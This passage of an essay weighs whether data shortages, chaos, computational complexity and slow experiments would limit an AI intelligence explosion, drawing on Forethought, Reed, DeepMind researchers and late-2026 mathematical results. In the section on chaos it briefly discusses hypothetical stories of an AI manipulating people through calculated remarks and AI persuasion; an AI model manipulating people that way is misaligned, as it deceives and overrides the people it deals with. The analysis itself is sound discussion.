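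If everyone took the supplement, the number of healthy people would rise from 1,000 to 1,400 under the first explanation and stay at 1,000 under the second. A survey of two billion people with the same percentages wouldn't show which is right. To settle it, someone would have to give the supplement to people chosen at random, or at least find out who exercises, though knowing who exercises would rule out only one rival explanation. An AI could use either explanation to predict who is healthy, but it would need to know which is true to change anything.

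### Running out of text

Developers also need data to build an AI, and today's models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need an enormous amount of data to acquire a skill. Forethought estimates that language models train on between 100,000 and a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed.

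The "data wall" is the point at which developers run out of good new text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will reach it later this decade, and note that models are growing faster than the supply of text they can learn from. If training sets grew threefold a year, finding ten times as much text would postpone that point by only about two years. Images and video may last longer.

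Better sample efficiency would move the data wall much further away, and people show that a brain can learn from far less data. The blogger Dynomight doubts that developers can simply copy how people do it. One reason for doubt is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape brains before anybody read a book. It can't have passed on many facts, because the human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, while the trillion-weight model described earlier holds 16 trillion. Evolution more likely passed on a good way of learning. This supports the idea that such a method exists, but developers might still take a long time to find it.

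### Training AI on its own output

Developers can also train models on synthetic (AI-generated) data. This risks "model collapse", in which each generation of models learns from the last one's output and gradually loses rare patterns in the original data.

For example, suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A model learns from the documents and writes 1,000 new ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the disease. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, in which case the next model can't learn about it. If every model trains only on its predecessor's output, the disease has about an 84% chance of vanishing within ten rounds. If developers keep the original documents in the mix, each new model can still learn about the disease from them.

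*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for data that follow a bell curve, collapse is inevitable if synthetic data replace all real data in every round. It also finds that keeping even 1% of real data changes the result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome also depends on how good the first model was and how the amount of training data changes.

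Researchers still disagree about whether mixing real and synthetic data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that errors level off if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data, but also a counterargument that this only delays collapse.

Most of this work has limited bearing on what leading developers do, because they don't have to accept everything a model writes. If a model answers 20% of hard questions correctly, and a checker passes every right answer but only 1% of the wrong ones, 96% of the answers that pass are right. The next model can then train on answers that are much more accurate than the first model's usual output. In the extreme case, the program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. It needed no human games because the rules determined who had won.

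A checker that passes 25% of the wrong answers spoils this, because only half of the answers it passes are right. Reed cites a real example of roughly this size, in which human maintainers of software projects would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a popular coding test. Synthetic data should therefore work best in mathematics, games and well-tested software, and worst where nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is good.

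### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought offers the most detailed argument that data won't prevent an intelligence explosion. It distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means too little data of a kind developers already have, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means the data contain examples of the right skill, but the examples aren't good enough, as when a worked solution comes from an average student instead of an expert. A shortage of coverage means the knowledge or skill is missing from the data. For example, a company might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built them.

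Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much during a software intelligence explosion. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Quality is more of a problem. Today, developers mostly improve their data by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and their work. Going beyond that ceiling requires AI to create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, which uses scarce chips.

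Experts can set problems that no person can solve and still recognise correct solutions, so an AI that solves one produces data above the ceiling. Companies already use this method. But making better data from scratch is probably harder than paying for an expert's time, so Forethought expects progress to slow as AI passes the ceiling.

Coverage becomes a problem when AI invents new techniques. Today's models understand the transformer, the design behind most language models, because people have written millions of articles, answers and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, the only material about it at first will be the AI's own description. An AI with human-level sample efficiency could learn from that, but today's models would struggle. They might fall behind human researchers on techniques they had invented, even while matching them on techniques they learned from people.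 Forethought calls the work needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax". AI could overcome it by writing a large and varied set of examples for each new technique, or by finding a better way to learn.

### Whether a constant handicap stops acceleration

Forethought concludes that a data bottleneck would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because it would make every step above the ceiling harder by about the same proportion. In its example, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck might stretch these to 6 and 1.5 months, but the second step would still take a quarter as long as the first.

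The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on what the handicap does. The table extends Forethought's example to a third step and adds two other kinds of handicap.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Every step needs an extra two-month wait | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Steps take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

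With a fixed wait, no step can take less than two months, so the acceleration fades, as it does with Ord's minimum generation time. Gathering data from the outside world would often cause this kind of delay.

A growing handicap does surprisingly little harm in the last row, because progress was accelerating so steeply to begin with. If each step takes a fraction *q* of the time of the one before, and the handicap grows by a factor of *g* at every step, progress keeps accelerating only while

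q × g < 1

In Forethought's example *q* is 0.25, so the handicap could nearly quadruple at every step and progress would still speed up. But if the steps would otherwise have taken 10, 9 and 8.1 months, *q* is 0.9. A handicap that starts at 1.5 and grows by just 20% a step lengthens them to 15, 16.2 and 17.5 months, so progress slows down.

So the argument is convincing if the explosion would have been violent, and much less so if it would barely have sustained itself. The estimates in the previous section leave both possibilities open. There is also reason to expect the handicap to grow for a while, because the first technique an AI invents still builds on human textbooks, but the tenth may build on nine others that no textbook covers. But if one of those inventions is a much better way to learn, the handicap could almost disappear.

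One reader of the essay raised a more serious objection. Good researchers have a sense of which ideas are worth testing, and they have to keep updating it as their field changes. If AI needs far more examples than people to do this, it may have to reach roughly human sample efficiency before a self-sustaining explosion is possible, rather than reaching it through the explosion.

Recent experience somewhat supports Forethought's view. In many areas, data quality has already been approaching the human ceiling, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. But more chips may have hidden a slowdown. Forethought would be surprised if data made an explosion take more than twice as long. It's less confident about the period before one starts, and thinks missing data might significantly delay AI that can do all of AI research.

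### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly lead to superintelligence in everything else. The title of *The Goodhart Singularity* refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests, and might only appear to be approaching superintelligence.

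Reed's central claim is that skill comes from practice, and practice needs real problems. He cites AI's uneven development as evidence. Companies build practice tasks for one weakness at a time, which they would hardly need to do if progress in coding carried over to everything else. He adds that better sample efficiency, or learning more from each example, can't help where there are no examples.

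Reed thinks simulations don't solve this because an AI can't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job is accurate. Some data also don't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product that no company has offered, since the customers don't know either. Reed compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where he plans for weeks and his opponents make the plan useless within minutes.

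Transformer reports a more practical version of his argument. Suppose every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered an AI's questions. Reed expects that developers would first need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could stretch an explosion by several years.

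Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds training environments for AI companies, describes similar limits. He told Transformer that his work on defending models against malicious instructions depends on a few top specialists, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Reed's argument applies least to AI research, because AI companies do that work every day and can watch their models fail at it. It also applies less to breaking into computers, where an attack on a copy of real software either works or doesn't. The argument is much stronger for running a company, winning an election or fighting a war. An AI could therefore be far ahead of people at improving AI while knowing less than an experienced mayor about how to run a city.

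### Whether learning carries over

The main reply is that an AI's way of learning can transfer even if what it has learned does not. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that finds the network's weights, can master both games. Developers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Forethought's most striking example is the human brain, which evolved for life on the savanna and which people now use for string theory.

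Forethought therefore expects AI researchers to develop a sample-efficient algorithm using some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as accounting software and the online game World of Warcraft. If it works on those, it will probably work on physical jobs too. The remaining data would then be quick to collect. A thousand people recording themselves at work for four months could provide about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

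The examples are less conclusive than they look. Chess and Go have perfect simulators and a clear winner, so AlphaZero's success doesn't show that an algorithm will work where feedback is slow and vague. The transformer also worked on images, but only after developers trained it on huge numbers of them. Of the three, only the brain shows that one algorithm can be both general and sample-efficient, and it evolved through constant testing in the real world. Reed similarly asks how researchers in a data centre could judge a learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems.

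Still, Forethought seems right that an AI wouldn't need to experience every job before it could learn any of them. An AI also has an advantage over a human apprentice, because its copies can work in a thousand offices and pool what they learn. The disagreement is then mostly about how long the AI needs access to those offices and whether anyone lets it in. Reed's objection is serious if the claim is that an AI could outpace humanity from inside a data centre. It matters much less if millions of businesses already use the AI every day and share their data with its developer.

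### The abstraction barrier

Even if an AI trained on human writing can learn what people already know how to do, it may not be able to form concepts that people have never had. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that it can't, which they call the "abstraction barrier" and credit to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner.

They illustrate it with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could work its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models learned those concepts from text, after people had developed them by observing the world and testing ideas against it.

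But no person could have derived general relativity from those texts either. After Newton published his laws in 1687, physicists took until 1915 to reach it, and they had new mathematics and instruments. A fairer test would compare the model with people who had the same texts, and would let both run experiments.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing a smaller leap by training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make "Einstein-style" breakthroughs, describes several similar attempts. In one, Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900 and told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly failed, but it once suggested that light breaks up into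 many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English texts from before 1931. They gave it examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, it changed a plus to a minus in a program that shifted letters forwards by five, so that the new program shifted them back. Larger versions of the model did slowly but steadily better.

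These tests provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The pre-1931 model has 13 billion weights, and its developers' next goal was only to match GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The model could also give some details of the Second World War because its training data accidentally included later text, so even a success would be hard to interpret.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests models on the easier task of recognising a conceptual breakthrough. A model with 20 billion weights had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. It was right 87% of the time when the descriptions named the historical episode, but 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when names and other identifiers were disguised. The exception was relativity, where it scored 100% throughout because the algebra revealed the answer. The model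 was evidently recalling the history of science rather than judging the ideas. But the model was small, and the test covered only five episodes, two of them invented.

Some researchers think the problem is more fundamental than size. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can generalise from examples and are getting good at proofs, but can't form a new explanation when data are scarce. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

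The best evidence against the barrier comes from mathematics. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also relied on ideas from the existing literature, as most mathematicians do. The later results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were much harder, so the claim that AI can only recombine what people have written now holds only if "recombine" is defined very broadly.

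Genewein and colleagues point out that even if the barrier holds for each AI, a large group of them could still outperform people through speed, numbers and memory. Developers might also get past the barrier by training AI on raw observations and letting it act in the world.

Mathematics may be a special case because a proof checker can quickly show whether a new idea works. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes discovery as happening on a small frontier of plausible guesses, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it. Even on that frontier, a model produces errors as well as discoveries, and outside mathematics, telling them apart usually requires observations.

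## Checking whether reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

An AI that could work out the results of experiments in advance would need to run very few. People have sometimes managed this. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot on the first night they looked. In 1859 he reported an irregularity in Mercury's orbit and proposed another unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained the irregularity in 1915 with general relativity, his theory of gravity.

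Le Verrier used similar reasoning to predict the planets Neptune and Vulcan, and astronomers had to look through telescopes to find out that only Neptune existed. A better reasoner would make fewer mistakes like Vulcan, but how many fewer depends on what the available data can show and how much calculation the problem requires.

### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. This is one of the boldest claims about how much can be inferred from little data. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After seven weeks, people have about four million bits, which turn out to be a picture of another universe. More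 pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth, physicists know roughly what to expect. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data.

Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability. An AI that starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely theories therefore needs at least 1,000 bits to single one out. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, so the amount of data isn't the problem.

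The problem is whether the data favour one theory over another. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence,

odds after the data = odds before × (chance of the data under theory A / chance of the data under theory B)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by about one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is about a nanometre, while one pixel covers about a millimetre, so a thousand more videos of the same kind wouldn't help much in telling the theories apart.

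A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the video wouldn't even reveal Newton's law of gravity, which says that all masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that distance because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and an enclosure that kept out the wind to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

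The video also fits simpler theories, such as that the ground pulls equally on everything or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

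A very good reasoner could probably infer from a few frames that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. Two frames give its speed and a third gives its acceleration, though it takes a fourth to test whether the acceleration is constant. The reasoner might even think of general relativity, because Einstein started from the idea that falling feels the same as floating in space. Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be under consideration, and titotal doesn't rule that out. But titotal does show that the AI would have no good reason to believe the theory, and therefore couldn't safely build anything that depended on it.

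One simple experiment would reveal more about gravity than years of thought. A pendulum clock on a 3,000-metre mountain loses roughly half a minute a day, because gravity is weaker further from the Earth's centre. This measurement rules out the theory that the ground pulls equally hard everywhere, but making it requires taking a clock up a mountain.

Any AI trained on the internet has already read about relativity, but the same condition applies to things nobody has discovered yet. Existing records may well contain many overlooked answers, as they did for Neptune and for fish oil. Where every remaining explanation fits the records equally well, though, a smarter reader can only choose the best next experiment.

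### The limits in DeepMind's table

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that apply to any superintelligence. The examples in the right-hand column are mostly ours.

| Limit | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals can't travel faster than light, and computing takes energy | A message to the far side of the Earth and back, along the surface, takes at least 0.13 seconds |
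| Real time | Some processes run at their own pace, and nobody can simulate them precisely enough | Organisms, economies and the weather |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time and energy | A factory |
| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision | The exact wind speed at every point on Earth |
| Complexity | Some problems take more calculation than anyone can afford | Finding the one combination that opens a well-made lock |
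| Logic | No general method can answer some kinds of question | Deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop |

Genewein and colleagues warn that these limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as "curing" ageing. One reason is that technology is often far from the limits. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's AI chips use tens of millions of times as much energy for a single arithmetic operation. Another reason is that people may not need what a limit rules out. For example, programmers can usually tell whether their own programs will stop, even though no program can determine this for every possible program.

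Ignorance and complexity restrict thinking the most, and both can be turned into numbers.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. If errors double every *T* days, an initial error *e* becomes *e* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* days. Once the error reaches some size *E*, the forecast is useless. The forecast horizon is therefore

t = T × log₂(E/e)

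Suppose forecast errors double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast horizon by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Each additional 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement, so an AI with far better instruments could forecast only a little further ahead.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives an example in which prediction becomes impossible within seconds. A ball bounces between three discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, placed *L* = 5 centimetres apart. If the ball is off course by a small distance *d*, it hits the curved edge at an angle that is wrong by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this error in the ball's direction, so by the next disc the ball is off course by at least 2*L*/*R* × *d*, or five times the original distance. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres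 after 12 bounces, enough to miss a disc entirely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming much more precisely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence could predict the 13th bounce.

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula suggests, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose an error takes five days to grow from the size of a large storm to the whole weather map, 2.5 days to grow from half the size of a large storm to its full size, 1.25 days for the step before that, and so on. The total never exceeds ten days, however small the initial error. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. If it holds, better measurements eventually extend forecasts by almost no time.

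Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos puts a low ceiling on how well even unlimited intelligence could do some tasks. They think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate, though nobody knows how much chaos in single neurons affects the brain as a whole. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI makes a remark that changes someone's tone of voice and sets off a long chain of events. Chaos is a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan such a chain, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could persuade people, because the AI systems that were more persuasive than experts didn't need to predict anyone's life months ahead.

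The best reply to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* came from a reader commenting on LessWrong's copy, who said that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. Good pinball players already work around such limits by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for ramps that return it to them, so it spends little time among the discs. Averages can also stay predictable when details don't, which is why we know that July will be warmer than January. And someone who can keep measuring and correcting doesn't need a long forecast, just as a pilot can fly through turbulence without predicting each gust. But this last method replaces prediction with a steady supply of new observations, so the AI would still have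 to deal with the outside world.

### AI weather forecasts

Weather forecasting shows how much AI can achieve in a chaotic system. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Developers trained them on about 40 years of data. An earlier estimate of 10³⁰ years applied only to forecasting by finding a past day almost identical to today and copying what happened next, though people had mistaken it for a limit on forecasting in general. Neural networks can instead learn patterns that apply to many different days.

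Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the models do well partly because their training data leave out small, fast motions in the air. The models learn the average effect of these motions without the rapidly growing errors that come with them. The version of Huawei's Pangu-Weather model that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward an hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. But in a much simpler simulated system, the AI trained on complete data also behaved more like the real system, and its forecasts were about seven times worse.

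The same omission means these models may miss the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the smallest errors grew too slowly at first. A model with this fault could make the weather look more predictable than it is.

That is a reason for caution about the most optimistic result so far. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the initial conditions in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, for 732 starting times in 2020 until its forecasts matched what had happened. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and some skill remained after 30 days, about twice the traditional two-week limit. But they needed to know the outcome to make the adjustments. When they gave the same initial conditions to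 Pangu-Weather, another weather model, its error fell by at most 21%.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then adjusted GraphCast itself and left the initial conditions alone. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so some of the earlier improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's errors rather than from describing the atmosphere more accurately. When they accepted changes to the initial conditions only if both models' forecasts improved, the gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%. This suggests that better initial conditions exist, but it is still unclear whether anyone could find them before the weather happens.

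### Searching through every possibility

A problem can also require too much calculation even when an AI has all the data it needs. Suppose a lock has *n* on-off switches and only one combination opens it. Finding that combination by trial takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The table is based on a computer that makes 10¹⁸ attempts a second, roughly the number of arithmetic operations the fastest supercomputers perform in that time.

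| Switches | Time to try every combination |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 second |
| 80 | 14 days |
| 100 | 40,000 years |
| 120 | 42 billion years |

A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more switches in the same time. The number of switches it can handle therefore grows with the logarithm of its speed, just as how far ahead one can predict a chaotic system grows with the logarithm of measurement precision.

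The ideal reasoner behind *That Alien Message* has this problem too. It considers every theory a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. Just listing every 100-bit program would take our computer 40,000 years. Genewein and colleagues point out that no computer can run this ideal exactly, and that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing compute for small gains.

Most practical problems are much easier than the lock, because partial answers provide clues. If each switch clicked when it was in the right position, 100 switches would take at most 100 attempts. In 2006, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, though the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. They could rule out vast numbers of routes at once without examining each one.

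Complexity theory mostly describes the worst case, the hardest version of a problem. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI can often avoid the worst case when it needs a good answer rather than the best one. For example, a delivery company loses little if its routes are 1% longer than the shortest possible. Worst-case limits matter more when only an exact answer will do, or when someone has deliberately removed the patterns that would make a problem easier, as designers of encryption try to do.

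### The hardness results of fall 2026

Experts can also be wrong about how hard a problem is. Computer scientists have proved few useful lower limits on how much calculation problems require, so they often rely on hypotheses that certain problems can't be solved faster than known methods allow. In October and November 2026, AI refuted several of these hypotheses.

Two of them concerned 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and experts believed that this took about *n*² steps. APSP asks for the quickest route between every two of the *n* places in a network, which they believed took about *n*³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. According to Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the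 proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

The practical saving is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new method takes at best about 1.6% fewer steps. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. These figures ignore the extra work in each step, which could easily outweigh the saving.

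The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has more practical importance. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken about *n* log *n* steps. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes a very slightly faster method that OpenAI published first. According to Andreas Maier's December article *The FFT Is Not Optimal*, OpenAI proved in November that, in the standard theoretical model, about *n* times the square root of log *n* steps are enough and no method can use fewer. For a million data points, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method would be roughly 4.5 times faster if everything else were equal. But these formulas leave out constant factors, which may be larger than that.

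AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions, or clauses, with up to three variables each. The hypothesis said that the time needed must grow exponentially, as 2^(ε*n*) for some fixed number ε above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the exponent to roughly

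n × log log n / √(log n)

This eventually falls below ε*n* for any ε, however small. *ETH is Dead* treats the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still said in November that the two companies "claim to refute" it. The refutation looks secure because other researchers have already built on the algorithms and there is a Lean version of Anthropic's argument.

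*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before the new algorithm beats older ones. For problems with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's original version needed about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Majdoddin, working with Claude, reduced this to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶, which is still far more than anyone could write down. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm built in the same way can help on problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

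The damage to theory is also smaller than it first appeared. Brunner and colleagues show that many results still hold if researchers replace the refuted hypothesis with a slightly weaker one from 1990, even though a *WIRED* headline called decades of computer science "irrelevant". The weaker hypothesis is that the time can't fall to 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms don't contradict it.

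AI has proved that some limits exist, as well as removing others. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the most important result in his field so far that year. The result can be illustrated by two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, there are shortcuts for calculating the determinant. A 20-by-20 determinant takes only a few thousand multiplications, although its full formula has 2.4 quintillion terms. The proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, so no AI will find one. However, computers can efficiently estimate the permanent when none of the numbers is negative.

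Expert belief that something is impossible is therefore weaker evidence against a claim about AI than it was a year ago, at least in mathematics. But hard calculations still take a lot of computation. The strongest objection is that algorithms that are impractical at first often become practical in later versions. Majdoddin's improvement took only days, and a different kind of algorithm might do far better. Matrix multiplication is a discouraging precedent, though, because researchers have lowered its exponent repeatedly since 1969 and most of the later methods are still too cumbersome to use.

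### Simulating molecules

Chemistry would benefit greatly if calculation could replace laboratory work. Physicists have known the equation that governs ordinary molecules since the 1920s, but solving it exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest molecules. The electrons all affect each other, so an exact solution has to cover every combination of their positions. Suppose a simulation allows 10 positions in each of three directions, or 1,000 in all. Describing one electron then takes 1,000 numbers, and describing two takes a million. Describing the 28 electrons in one sodium–chlorine pair of table salt takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

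Chemists therefore use approximations. The cost of density functional theory, the most popular one, typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms. A more accurate method called coupled cluster grows with about the seventh power. If both took one minute for 10 atoms, larger molecules would take this long:

| Atoms | Density functional theory | Coupled cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
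| 100 | 17 hours | 19 years |
| 1,000 | 2 years | 190 million years |

Simulations can also be easier than the worst case. Electrons that are far apart hardly affect each other, so newer programs save a lot of time by ignoring most of those interactions. Quantum computers may eventually help with some molecules. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations than people have, though nobody knows how much better they can get. But even a perfect simulation needs data about the material being simulated. For example, the electrical properties of a piece of silicon depend on its impurities, which someone has to measure.

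### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold is the best example of AI replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Finding a protein's actual shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them.

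It learned to do this from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades and shared in a public database. It didn't search through all the shapes or solve the equations of physics. It also used the sequences of related proteins from many species, which contain hints about the shape. If two links touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other.

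The laboratory work behind AlphaFold's training data cost about $17 billion, using a common rough estimate of $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold made a huge number of later experiments unnecessary, but only because it could learn from so many earlier ones. Few other problems have an experimental record this large, consistent and public. AlphaFold is also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and we can't tell from a protein's shape whether a drug that binds to it will be safe.

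### Estimating how many experiments remain

Imperfect predictions can still save a lot of laboratory time. Suppose 100 out of a million chemicals would work as a drug, so finding one by random testing takes about 10,000 tests. A simulation that approves 90% of the good chemicals and 1% of the bad ones leaves about 10,100 candidates, 90 of them good. Finding a good one then takes about 112 tests. If the simulation approved only 0.01% of the bad ones, it would take about two tests.

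An AI with excellent simulations could therefore reduce laboratory work by a factor of thousands in a field like this. False approvals matter more than missed opportunities because the bad chemicals are far more common. To estimate this reduction for a real problem, we would need to know how often the simulation has been wrong on similar cases, and a completely new kind of problem may not have any.

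Plans with many steps leave less room for error. If an AI's predictions are right 90% of the time at each step, a plan with ten untested steps has a 35% chance of working. If the AI can test each step and repeat the ones that fail, it will need about 11 attempts on average to finish all ten. The tests add little work in this example, but each one takes as long as the experiment.

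## Checking the experiments

An AI will still have to run some experiments, however good its simulations are. How long these take depends on how fast the process being studied is, how many rounds must be run in sequence, and how many subjects each round needs. Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds and subjects, but it can seldom speed up the process itself, such as the growth of cells.

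### The speed of the process

*E. coli* bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, while human cells in a dish take about a day. Growing a million cells from one requires 20 doublings, which take about seven hours for the bacteria and 20 days for the human cells. A study of how a drug affects the lifespan of mice takes two or three years because mice live that long.

Researchers can sometimes speed up a process. Many chemical reactions go roughly twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature. At 40°C above its normal temperature, a metal part might therefore corrode 2⁴ = 16 times as fast, and ten years of damage would take seven and a half months. But heat can also cause reactions that would never happen in normal use. To check for this, an engineer needs a part that has aged at the normal speed, and a clever engineer would look for one that is already ten years old to avoid the wait.

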